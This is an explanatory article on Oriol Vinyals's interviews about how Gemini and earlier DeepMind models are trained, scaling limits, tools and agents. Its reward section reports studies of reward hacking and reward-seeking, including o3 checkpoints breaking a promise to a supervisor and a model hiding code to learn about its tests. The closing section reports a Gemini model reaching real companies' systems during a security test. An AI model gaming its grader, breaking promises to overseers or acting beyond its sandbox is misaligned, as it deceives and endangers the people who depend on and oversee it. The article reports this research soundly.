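# Oriol Vinyals on how Gemini is trained and what comes next: the DeepMind podcast and other interviews, 2023 to 2026

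## Vinyals, Gemini and his interviews up to August 2024

Oriol Vinyals is a machine-learning researcher who helped lead Gemini, Google's main AI model, from its start in 2023 until August 2026, when he left to co-found the startup Discovery Loop. In interviews during those years, and in several earlier ones, he explained how such models learn, why making them larger brings diminishing gains, and where he expected the next improvements to come from. He gave his fullest account in December 2024, when he spoke with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast. He had stated some of his views publicly more than two years before that.

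### Career

Most of his work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a body of examples. Vinyals took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013 and joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. In 2014 he published *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le. The paper showed that a network could turn one sequence into another. For example, it could take in an English sentence and produce a French one, word by word, without a hand-built grammar. PrometheusRoot's *Oriol Vinyals* lists the paper among the direct ancestors of today's language models. Google Translate later adopted the method, according to CERN's short biography *Vinyals, Oriol*.

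Another early project was distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Vinyals recalled its beginnings in a May 2026 conversation among Gemini's leaders, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Geoffrey Hinton had tried the idea on a collection of images small enough for a laptop, and Vinyals wanted to show that it worked at scale. He sat by the desk of Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, while Dean wrote the code. They trained 50 networks on 300 million images, each specialising in a category such as cars or wild animals, and then trained one network to match the output of all 50. It was much more accurate than any single network they could have trained on the raw data.

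The gain comes from the extra information the small network gets from each picture. An ordinary label gives one fact, such as that the picture contains a sports car. The large networks give a probability for every category, which also shows how much this sports car resembles a taxi and how little it resembles a wolf.

After moving to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, Vinyals led AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II from recordings of human matches and by playing against itself. It reached Grandmaster level in 2019. That August he appeared on DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), which Fry already presented. Vinyals, a former professional player, guided her as she tried the game, which can require up to 800 clicks a minute. He also explained how AlphaStar had learned to beat a top professional.

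### Gato, memory and human-level AI: the interviews of 2022

Three years later he was working on networks that could do many things at once. In July 2022 he talked for over two hours in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, much of it about Gato, which DeepMind had recently released. Gato was a multimodal model, meaning one that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video. It was also an agent, which Vinyals defined as a system that can act. It sends an action to an environment, receives a new observation, and uses that to produce the next action. Gato's single network of about a billion weights could chat, play Atari games and control a robot.

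Gato's software turned all these activities into the same kind of data, a series of tokens. Tokens are the small pieces that software cuts data into before a network processes it. Vinyals compared them to puzzle pieces laid out in a line. In English text, a token is usually a common run of letters such as "ing", and very frequent words get their own token. Gato's software compressed images into tokens for small patches of pixels, and did something similar with joystick moves and the forces in a robot's joints.

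Each token is then just an integer. In Vinyals's made-up example, text uses the integers up to 10,000, images use the next 10,000, and actions use the range above that. A few moments of an Atari game might be encoded as 10,001, 10,004, 10,005, and the correct next number might be 20,006, which represents a move. The training procedure, which Vinyals called "almost the most boring algorithm you could imagine", adjusts the weights to make that number more probable and repeats this across an enormous mixture of web text and recorded play by other DeepMind agents.

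This numbering doesn't connect the word "cat" to a picture of a cat. The network has to learn any connection from the data, such as captioned photographs. Inside the network, every token has its own list of real numbers, which training also adjusts. Vinyals said the lists for the word and for the pixels might become aligned.

Gato played less well than the specialised agents whose games it had imitated. The team had hoped that knowledge from text would improve its performance in games, but Vinyals conceded that they had not quite seen this benefit. He attributed this partly to Gato's small size, as networks of 100 billion weights were already common. He also thought the training data needed more context, such as a sentence telling the model that an Atari game was about to begin. Fridman read out a tweet in which Vinyals had written that Gato "is not the end, it's the beginning".

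Two of Vinyals's complaints in that interview are relevant to what came later. One was about memory. A model's weights don't change after training, so it retains nothing from its conversations except what fits into its working memory. In 2022 that was about 2,000 words, and anything earlier was lost. Vinyals saw a partial way around this. If a user shows a model a few worked examples of a new task, it will often follow the same pattern without retraining.

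Vinyals also complained about the waste in starting almost every new model from random weights and throwing the old ones away, which he found "very sad". Flamingo, another DeepMind model, partly avoided this by reusing Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. DeepMind kept those weights fixed and added about 10 billion more for handling images. The combined model could hold a conversation about a photograph. Vinyals said it was still "extraordinarily hard" to enlarge trained networks in general without losing what they had learned.

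Vinyals largely agreed with Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods able to use more computing power win in the end. He thought scale was necessary, though possibly not sufficient. He was less sure about search, the other half of Sutton's recipe, in which a program tries many possibilities and keeps the best. Search needs some way of telling good attempts from bad. Go provides one because each game has a winner, but most tasks have no such clear measure of success. He acknowledged that AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, had got a long way with large models and massive search.

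The same difficulty shaped his forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers have no agreed test for it. Vinyals told Fridman he was "definitely convinced" that AI would reach human level in his lifetime. He called going far beyond that level possible, but "not so clear". He reasoned that a model trained to imitate human data can plausibly get as far as humans, but needs reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to go further. He doubted that anyone could write down a score for intelligence in general.

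In December of that year El País ran an interview by Manuel G. Pascual under a headline quoting Vinyals as saying that our generation will see artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses human intelligence. The prediction would come true even if a machine only matched human intelligence, though it sounds bolder than what he had said in July. Both predictions are hard to get wrong, since a lifetime gives them several decades to come true.

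### How Gemini began

At that point Google was building large models in two laboratories. Dean helped to steer Google Brain's work, which included Pathways and the language model PaLM, while Vinyals led efforts towards general-purpose models at DeepMind. Dean told the May 2026 gathering that he had written a half-page memo calling the division silly, because it split the company's best ideas and computing power between teams that barely collaborated. He wanted one group to build one model. The name Gemini, Latin for twins, refers to the two laboratories.

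Work began in early 2023. Vinyals became a technical lead alongside Dean, and Noam Shazeer, a Google veteran who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, became the third in August 2024. The argument for pooling efforts was largely about scale. A single large model needs data teams, infrastructure teams and many processors, and Shazeer thought one such effort far better than "five small, fragmented ones". Vinyals argued from Google's products, which already relied on many separate machine-learning models. He thought one model stronger than their average would be a leap for the whole company, even if nobody yet knew whether a single product could be built around it.

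Much of the plan for the model came from Pathways. Dean listed three ambitions: one model for many tasks, the ability to handle every kind of data, and a very large network in which only some components are active for any given task. Vinyals added that tool use and agent capabilities had been part of the foundation from the beginning.

The merger also changed how people worked. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-standing research leader at DeepMind, said that ten years earlier AI research had been closer to academic exploration and how teams were organised hardly mattered, but that a model like Gemini required a focused operation. The four speakers had run the project and were talking on Google's own show in the week of a product launch, and they said little about any friction. Dean did admit that large teams in London and California, eight hours apart, are "never a recipe for easy collaboration".

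Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in *Introducing Gemini*. Vinyals's public remarks from that year are few, and the best documented are his defence of the launch video. The Decoder (2023), in *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, reports that Google had fed the model still images and typed prompts, although the video appeared to show Gemini talking with a person and responding to a live camera. Vinyals replied on X that the prompts and outputs were real, "shortened for brevity", and that the video illustrated what developers might build. He then posted his own demonstration, which combined images with written prompts.

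His demonstration showed that Gemini could interpret pictures, which few people had disputed. Critics objected that viewers had come away believing in a live speech and video interaction that did not exist.

The Decoder's second objection was to how Google compared Gemini Ultra, the largest version, with GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Google advertised the top score, which it obtained by having Gemini Ultra generate 32 reasoned answers to each question and generally taking the consensus. The GPT-4 score beside it came from a simpler method, with five worked examples in the prompt and a single answer. Under that method, Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4, so the comparison was unfair. Gemini Ultra's two results also showed how much a model's score can depend on the computation used for each answer, with the weights unchanged.

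### The No Priors interview of August 2024

Eight months after the launch, Vinyals talked with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil for about 45 minutes on the No Priors episode *Google DeepMind's Vision for AI, Search and Gemini with Oriol Vinyals* (2024). They began with Gemini's place in Google Search and in chatbots, then discussed what the programme called infinite context length. A model's context window, or working memory, is the amount of input it can take into account at once. Vinyals had found context windows very limited in 2022.

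The technical report on Gemini 1.5, which Vinyals co-wrote in 2024, described a context window of "millions of tokens". In 2022 he had guessed that an English word takes two to five tokens, which is on the high side. Even at five, a million tokens come to 200,000 words, a hundred times the old limit and enough for a long book. The other half of his complaint still applied, because a model with a large context does not change its weights as it processes its input.

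The longest part of the interview, about seventeen minutes, dealt with scaling and reward functions, the formulas that score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. No Priors also lists models' reasoning abilities among the challenges he discussed. The two subjects are connected because reasoning improves fastest where something can check the answer, as a test suite checks a program. Essays and advice have no such check. A model can grade its own work, but the same weights produce both the answer and the grade, so a gap in its knowledge may well make both wrong.

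Vinyals had described the human side of this problem to Fridman. No formula measures how exciting a conversation is, so people would have to label examples to train a system to hold exciting conversations, and the system could only be as good as their labels. Truthfulness seemed somewhat more tractable to him, since software can compare at least some statements with what is on the internet.

He and his hosts then discussed the choice between general and specialised systems. His career supplies evidence for both. Gemini was a bet on the general model, but Gato had performed worse than its specialised predecessors. He had also told Fridman that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed components made for that one problem. He thought this was perfectly all right, because protein folding is important enough to solve by whatever means work, though such components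 may be of no use anywhere else.

The timing of AGI came up towards the end. He also discussed AGI elsewhere that year, giving a keynote at ICLR (2024), a large machine-learning conference, in a workshop called "How Far Are We From AGI". *Lessons from Oriol Vinyals* quotes him naming "bootstrapping research and science" among the uses of AI that excited him. The hosts also asked whether the next generation would study computer science at all. Vinyals thought people drawn to the subject could fruitfully look for "the corners of the space that AI hasn't gotten into".

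## December 2024: how a model is trained and why scale yields less

Fry interviewed Vinyals again in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024), a 49-minute podcast episode released on 12 December. They spent most of the first half hour discussing what training does to a network, why larger networks were bringing smaller gains, and where training goes wrong.

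### From random weights to a finished model

Vinyals started with the neuron, according to the edited transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024). A neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by the weight on that connection, then combines the results into a new number. Fry suggested thinking of water flowing between neurons through pipes, with the weights as the widths of the pipes. Vinyals liked this, and added that a model has millions of neurons and billions or even trillions of pipes. The analogy is slightly too simple, because a weight can also be negative, in which case a strong signal from one neuron reduces another's output.

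The pipes start with random widths. In the first phase, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them until the network imitates a huge amount of human data, such as recorded matches for a game or more or less everything on the internet for a language model. Most of the computing power goes into this phase. By the end the network writes sensible English or makes plausible moves, but it has only learned what is typical. If a user asks for a poem, it produces the sort people post online, which is not necessarily a good one.

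Post-training is supposed to make the model produce only good poems. The model writes a whole poem and receives a score of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is mediocre. In a game, a win earns 1 and a loss 0. The algorithm then adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A single score doesn't identify which line made a poem good, so the method needs a great many attempts. Choices that appear more often in successful attempts gradually become more probable. Vinyals had argued in 2022 that a model needs this phase to surpass people. For language models it was often fairly short, because clean scores were hard to get.

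After training stops, engineers may remove neurons that contribute little so that the model needs less compute to run. Every user gets the same frozen weights. Vinyals gave Gemini 1.5 Flash as an example of one such set of weights.

### The same recipe since AlphaGo?

Vinyals told Fry that these two steps had hardly changed from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, through AlphaStar to the language models of 2024. He acknowledged that the networks had changed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist when DeepMind began training programs on Atari games.

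AlphaStar is good evidence for his view. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered the program anonymously on StarCraft II's official servers at different stages of its training, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. After imitation alone, it was rated 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days by reinforcement learning in a league of almost 900 versions of itself, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main ones. The final versions were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races they played, above 99.8% of ranked players.

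Imitation saved time, and it also gave reinforcement learning something to reward. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program has up to 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps before the game is won or lost. An untrained program would almost never find a winning strategy by chance.

A smaller experiment on a single map supports this. Vinyals and colleagues used a rating scale on which a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. An agent that learned without human data scored 149. An agent trained only by imitation scored 936, and adding reinforcement learning raised that to 1,020. The rating rose to 1,540 when the team also penalised the agent for drifting away from human play and rewarded it for following strategies from human matches. Most of the second phase's benefit in this experiment therefore depended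 on continuing to use human data, although Vinyals described that phase to Fry as leaving imitation behind.

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, doesn't fit the recipe because it skipped imitation. Fridman introduced it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* as a system that "learned all by itself" to play Go better than any human. This works in Go because even two players who move at random will finish a game and one of them will win, which gives the algorithm something to learn from straight away. Random words, however, practically never make a good poem, so language models need imitation for the same reason AlphaStar did, and Vinyals's claim holds up for them.

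### Why ten times the size buys so little

Fry asked whether the gains from making models larger were levelling off. Vinyals said progress this way was getting harder, and that nobody should expect the next three years to match the last three. Each further improvement of the same size takes about ten times as many weights. The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* quotes him comparing this to tidying a room. The first ten minutes make a massive difference, but after seven hours another ten minutes are "not going to make any difference at all".

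Vinyals had helped to put numbers on this two years earlier. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million weights to more than 16 billion. Vinyals was one of the co-authors. They fitted a scaling law to the results, which is a formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows:

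L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 1.94 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

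Chinchilla, the model the team built to test its conclusions, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a predicted loss of 1.94. The table shows what the formula predicts for larger networks trained on the same text.

| Weights | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
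|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.937 | |
| 700 billion | 1.891 | 0.045 |
| 7 trillion | 1.871 | 0.021 |
| 70 trillion | 1.861 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | 1.853 | |

Each tenfold increase in network size removes a little over half of the remaining size penalty. The gains therefore keep shrinking, which is harsher than the rule Vinyals gave Fry. His rule works if "the same improvement" means the same proportion of the remaining penalty. Network size doesn't change the data penalty, so no network trained on that text, however large, can get its loss below 1.85. Ten times the text and ten times the weights would bring the loss down to 1.81. But computation grows with the product of the two, so this would take about 100 times as much, and someone would have to find the extra text.

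The paper is best known for its advice to double the amount of training text whenever the number of weights doubles. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation, with a quarter of the weights and over four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building networks too large for their data.

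That was a better model for the same money, and Vinyals told Fry that Gemini was benefiting from other gains of this kind. His team could change the network's design, filter out poor data, present the data in a different order or train for longer. Because a full training run is expensive, the team saved these improvements and put them into the next model together. The curve in the table does not account for such improvements.

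The constants in the formula are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce them at the research group Epoch AI. They recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. The original software had stopped before finding the best fit, and the published exponents had lost accuracy in rounding. Their own version is:

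L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, or 1.93 with ten times the weights, and a floor of 1.89. The first tenfold increase still lowers the loss by about 0.045, so the argument for diminishing returns still holds. The correction matters more for data. The old constants imply that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although the team used 20. The new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the paper's two other methods of estimation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the basic guidance. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes as the compute budget grows.

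Developers now often depart from that ratio because it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than the ratio implies. This practice makes good text even more valuable.

### Running out of text

Fry suggested to Vinyals that the size of a network has no real limit, whereas humans have only written so much. He disagreed about size. A large network has to run on a grid of chips that constantly exchange data, and limits such as the speed of light make bigger grids less efficient, so at some point a larger model isn't worth training. But he agreed that text is limited. Once a model has trained on the whole internet, developers can only move down the table.

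Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, might help. Researchers could have a model rewrite existing text so that the same knowledge appears in several forms. Fry asked about a more ambitious idea, having Gemini write its own internet and training the next Gemini on it. Vinyals said researchers could run interesting experiments on this, but on the face of it he thought it was a bad idea that would make the model worse. Rewriting a body of text doesn't add information to it.

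He still had some hope, because current algorithms don't extract everything the text contains. If models learn general principles from their data, they might also produce useful material that goes beyond it. He was inclined to think this could push the limit back slightly.

Training on self-made data clearly worked for AlphaZero. It trained only on its own games, but the rules of Go determined who won each one, and that result was new information. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia gets no comparable information about whether its sentences are right.

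Video was the other large reserve of training data. Vinyals thought it might contain, as The Decoder quoted him, "a lot of laws of physics, a lot of how the world works", even without words attached, but nobody had yet managed to extract this. Developers almost always train models on images and videos with written descriptions, so the model learns to connect what it sees with things people have already put into words. Gemini could pick three interesting moments out of a film, but Fry pointed out that it could not look at the night sky and work out how the planets move, and Vinyals agreed. He felt that learning from video alone ought to work, since people learn partly by watching the world, but he had no result showing that it did.

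The day after the episode came out, Sutskever made the same argument more bluntly at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference in Vancouver. He was there to accept an award for the 2014 paper he had written with Vinyals and Le. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Computing power was still growing, he said, but "we have but one internet". In a longer extract in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he compares data to a fossil fuel and says that AI has already reached peak data.

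Vinyals and Sutskever largely agreed about the problem, and their remedies overlapped. Sutskever also mentioned synthetic data and models that weigh several answers before choosing one, which is close to the longer thinking that Vinyals saw as a second way to scale. But Sutskever predicted that pretraining "as we know it" would end, while Vinyals described it as yielding less and less. Sutskever's qualifier makes his prediction hard to test, because either man could claim to have been right if a laboratory pretrained a model partly on synthetic text.

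Their views later diverged further. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* reports his view that AI has gone from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research", while Vinyals sounded more confident about pretraining by late 2025.

### Scores that a model can exploit

Post-training has a different difficulty, which is how to score the model's outputs. For poems and other work that no program can check, developers collect a limited number of human preferences and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs. Vinyals guessed that such a model might judge outputs reasonably well 80% of the time.

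That would be helpful as a second opinion, but it is risky to train against. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, and the highest scores include the reward model's worst mistakes. Vinyals gave an example from chess. Suppose the scoring wrongly treats a pawn on a certain square as a sure win, in a position that no sensible player would reach. The algorithm may discover this and keep aiming for that position, collecting the reward without learning good chess. Human examples contain few such positions, so nothing in the reward model's training corrected the mistake. Its scores become less reliable as the model being trained moves further from ordinary play.

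Fry suggested adding another model as a final arbiter. Vinyals replied that training the arbiter would run into the same shortage of reliable judgments. The real standard may be an expert's opinion, and experts are far too slow. He imagined a training system that updates its weights in three seconds and then needs experts to review 10,000 outputs. If each review took a minute, keeping up would require 200,000 experts working without a break.

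In Vinyals's chess example, the program finds a flaw by trial and error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can also teach a model to aim directly at satisfying its grader, a behaviour known in the paper as reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

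A model that tries to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that tries to do the task, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To separate them, the researchers gave models false beliefs about what the grader and users preferred. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in a predictable way. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test.

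They started with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of the run, the models sided more and more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among those three changed much less. This result is an average over 14 coding tests. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), shows a clear rise on some of them and mixed evidence on others.

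In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already near 87% before it saw any fake documents, so the 9% is more revealing. The model could keep its word, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

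These figures come from a run that left out safety training, so they don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it. But they suggest that a more accurate reward model would solve only part of Vinyals's problem. A model that optimizes for reward from an accurate grader will score well throughout training, but may still behave differently when nothing appears to be grading it.

Exact tests don't remove the problem either. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. The problem also matters more now than when Vinyals called post-training relatively short, because by July 2026, according to Højmark and colleagues, every leading laboratory was scaling up reinforcement learning.

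## December 2024: tools, thinking, memory and the approach to AGI

The gains from larger networks were shrinking, and reliable scores for post-training were scarce. Vinyals therefore spent much of the conversation on what engineers could add to a trained model: tools, more time to work on an answer, and better memory.

### A processor with a digital body

The Decoder reports that Vinyals compared the trained model to a "CPU". A CPU is the chip that carries out a computer's calculations, and it is of little use without a disk, a screen or a network connection. A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. Vinyals wanted to give it a "digital body" of tools that would let it act, such as a search engine, a browser and a way to run code it writes.

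To use these tools, the model writes a request, such as a search query, in an agreed format. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to generate its next step. Vinyals had described the same loop of action and observation for Gato in 2022, when the environment was an Atari game or a robot. Tools also get around one drawback of frozen weights, because a model that finished training months ago can look up yesterday's news.

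Vinyals's main example, in Wallstreetcn's transcript, was asking a general model to learn StarCraft. It would watch videos, read forums, download the game and practise, working on the weaknesses it found. A few weeks later it might email to say it could now play and suggest a match. He did not think this was far-fetched. He thought that the ability to act and to learn new things contributed most to making models general, and that this was why AGI felt closer to many people.

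AlphaStar needed a team to collect human matches and build a training league for one game. In the new example, nobody does this preparation, so the model has to learn to play well from written advice by itself. Models still struggled with this after the summer of 2025. Yi Tay, a Google DeepMind researcher, discussed a similar test in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*. In that test, the model has to complete the catalogue of creatures in a Pokémon game by finding guides on the web and following them as it plays. Tay said models could not yet "consistently apply knowledge they look up".

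Vinyals acknowledged that most requests do not need anything this elaborate. For example, someone who likes rice and wants a dinner idea will not wait three weeks for the research.

### Thinking as another way to scale

Thinking, or reasoning, means that a model generates intermediate steps for itself before it answers. Vinyals gave the example of a user who describes his interests and political views and asks for a positive summary of yesterday's news. A model with a search tool can find some articles and write the summary straight away, and the user can then ask for changes.

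A model that thinks would do more before it replied. It might retrieve articles from about a hundred news outlets and summarise each one, without showing the summaries to the user. It would then group them by topic and check any that looked doubtful, for instance by reading what people were saying about them online. It would write its short answer only once it judged the answer good enough.

The intermediate text helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it generates. If it answers at once, it has to compare a hundred articles while composing the first sentence. Writing summaries first splits the work into steps, and each later step can build on the summaries. But if the model misreads an article, the error may pass from the summary into the final answer.

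Vinyals called this a new axis of scaling because a developer can use more computation on an answer without changing the weights. He hoped it would improve summaries, poems and mathematics, and get past some of the limits of pretraining. Google had already used a crude version in 2023 to raise Gemini Ultra's advertised score on MMLU.

Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights, like Chinchilla, needs about 70 trillion operations for an answer of 500 tokens. If it generates 50,000 tokens, including its thinking, it needs a hundred times as many, about 7 quadrillion. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, enough for more than 80 million of these long answers. A developer can therefore use the extra computation for a difficult question and skip it for the dinner suggestion, whereas a larger network would need more computation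 for every answer, including the easy ones.

Fry recalled a conversation from 2019 about two systems of human thought, a fast, intuitive one and a slow, deliberate one. Vinyals agreed that the aim was to combine them. A player can make the move that feels right, but will often find a better one by considering alternatives.

For a single game, programmers can write the procedure for considering alternatives. AlphaGo's developers gave it a search that tried out possible moves and the replies to them. But no single procedure of this kind would work for news summaries, poems and holiday plans. Vinyals's solution was to have the model generate its own way of thinking about each request, without programmed steps such as summarising the news articles first. He said it was too early to know whether this was the only way or the best one, and that the answer might take another five years.

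This also changed the problem he had raised with search in 2022, the lack of a clear measure of success. A model that chooses its own steps can start without such a measure, but it still has to determine which steps to keep and when to stop. In the news example, the model makes both decisions itself, so it can get them wrong with high confidence.

Fry asked whether thinking would extend to planning, such as whether a model could look through her calendar, work out when she would be paid, and remind her to wait until the January sales to book a holiday. Vinyals said models could plan, but that such a request could become very complex because the model would have to combine information from several places and tailor the answer to one person.

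### Three kinds of memory

Vinyals described three ways a language model can remember things. The first is its weights, which hold a compressed, imprecise record of much of the internet. The model can draw on this record without looking anything up.

The second is retrieval with a search engine. Wallstreetcn's transcript has "contextual memory", but Vinyals probably said "episodic memory", neuroscientists' term for memory of particular events. The transcript seems to have been translated back from Chinese, and the usual Chinese term for episodic memory literally means something like "memory of situations". His example also fits episodic memory. He could recall only fragments of his first day at Google, such as being in a room and meeting someone, while a model with a search engine can retrieve every word and picture of an article from years ago.

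The third is working memory, the context window. In the news example, it holds the articles, the draft summaries and the model's notes on how they relate. A hundred articles averaging 800 words would come to 80,000 words, and the context windows of 2022 would have held two or three of the articles. Vinyals said that with Gemini's much longer window, a user could upload a whole film and have the model connect objects in different scenes.

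Fry wondered whether a longer context window was always better, since people's working memory is limited. Vinyals saw no reason to copy human limits, and thought that a computer able to remember every Wikipedia article should do so. But he added that too much information can also overwhelm a neural network, so compressing it might help. The thinking model in his news example does this when it replaces an article with a summary.

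None of these three, as he described them, fully explains the StarCraft example. The model has to improve over weeks of practice, but its weights are frozen, a search engine finds what other people have published, and a context window eventually fills up. The model would need to store what it learned from its own games. It could write notes to files and read them before each match, but a note about when to attack is a poor substitute for the skill AlphaStar acquired by adjusting its weights. Vinyals discussed file-like storage outside the weights in a 2026 interview, *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*.

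### The Gemini 2.0 agents

The episode ended with a brief overview of agents that Google was showing with its new model. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) describes four kinds, all prototypes. The first version of the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could call Google Search and run code without a separate system to manage the tools.

Project Astra was an assistant for Android phones that could talk with its user about what the camera showed. It could use Google's search and maps, remember up to ten minutes of the current session, and recall some earlier conversations. Jules was a coding agent that could plan a fix for a reported bug and carry it out under a developer's supervision.

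Google also built agents that watched a video game on the screen and suggested what to do next. They could look up advice on the web, and Google was testing them with the developer Supercell on games including *Clash of Clans*. They shared some elements with Vinyals's StarCraft agent, but they advised a human player and did not spend weeks learning to play.

Project Mariner came closest to the digital body. It worked through a Chrome extension, reading the page and then typing, scrolling and clicking to complete a task. It set a record on WebVoyager, a test on real websites, by completing 83.5% of the tasks. Hassabis admitted that it was slow and not always accurate. Google restricted it to the browser tab the user had open and made it ask for confirmation before buying anything.

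Google launched Deep Research at the same time. Pichai says in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that it explores a complex topic and compiles a report for the user. This is similar to what Vinyals's imaginary news reader does.

Vinyals's forecast went well beyond these prototypes. He said that anything a person can do in a browser "these things can do in principle", and that they would improve as they got better at understanding what users wanted and at thinking. The words "in principle" make the forecast hard to refute, because one correct flight booking is enough to show that the task is possible. A traveller needs the agent to book the right flight every time.

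The evidence since then shows rapid progress, but reliability still lags. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

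Weeks of independent work, as in the StarCraft example, therefore seem more plausible than they did in 2024. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks.

OSWorld 2.0 is a closer test of the browser forecast. It gives agents multi-step tasks on a working computer, such as managing files and configuring software. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sai, an agent from Simular, scored 73% in August 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. Even Sai failed about a quarter of the tasks. Both scores are lower than Mariner's on WebVoyager, but that doesn't mean agents got worse, because the two tests cover different tasks.

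METR's results also show the difference between checkable and uncheckable work that had troubled Vinyals when he discussed reward models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Sandboxes and what the episode left out

While listing the tools agents use, Vinyals said developers have to be careful with the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, so that the model can't do things they didn't intend. He thought this mattered even for models that weren't very advanced, and would matter more as models became more capable.

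Events in 2026 supported his point. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model's task was to obtain information from a fictional company inside a test environment, but a real company had the same name. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had left internet access available by mistake. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar incidents.

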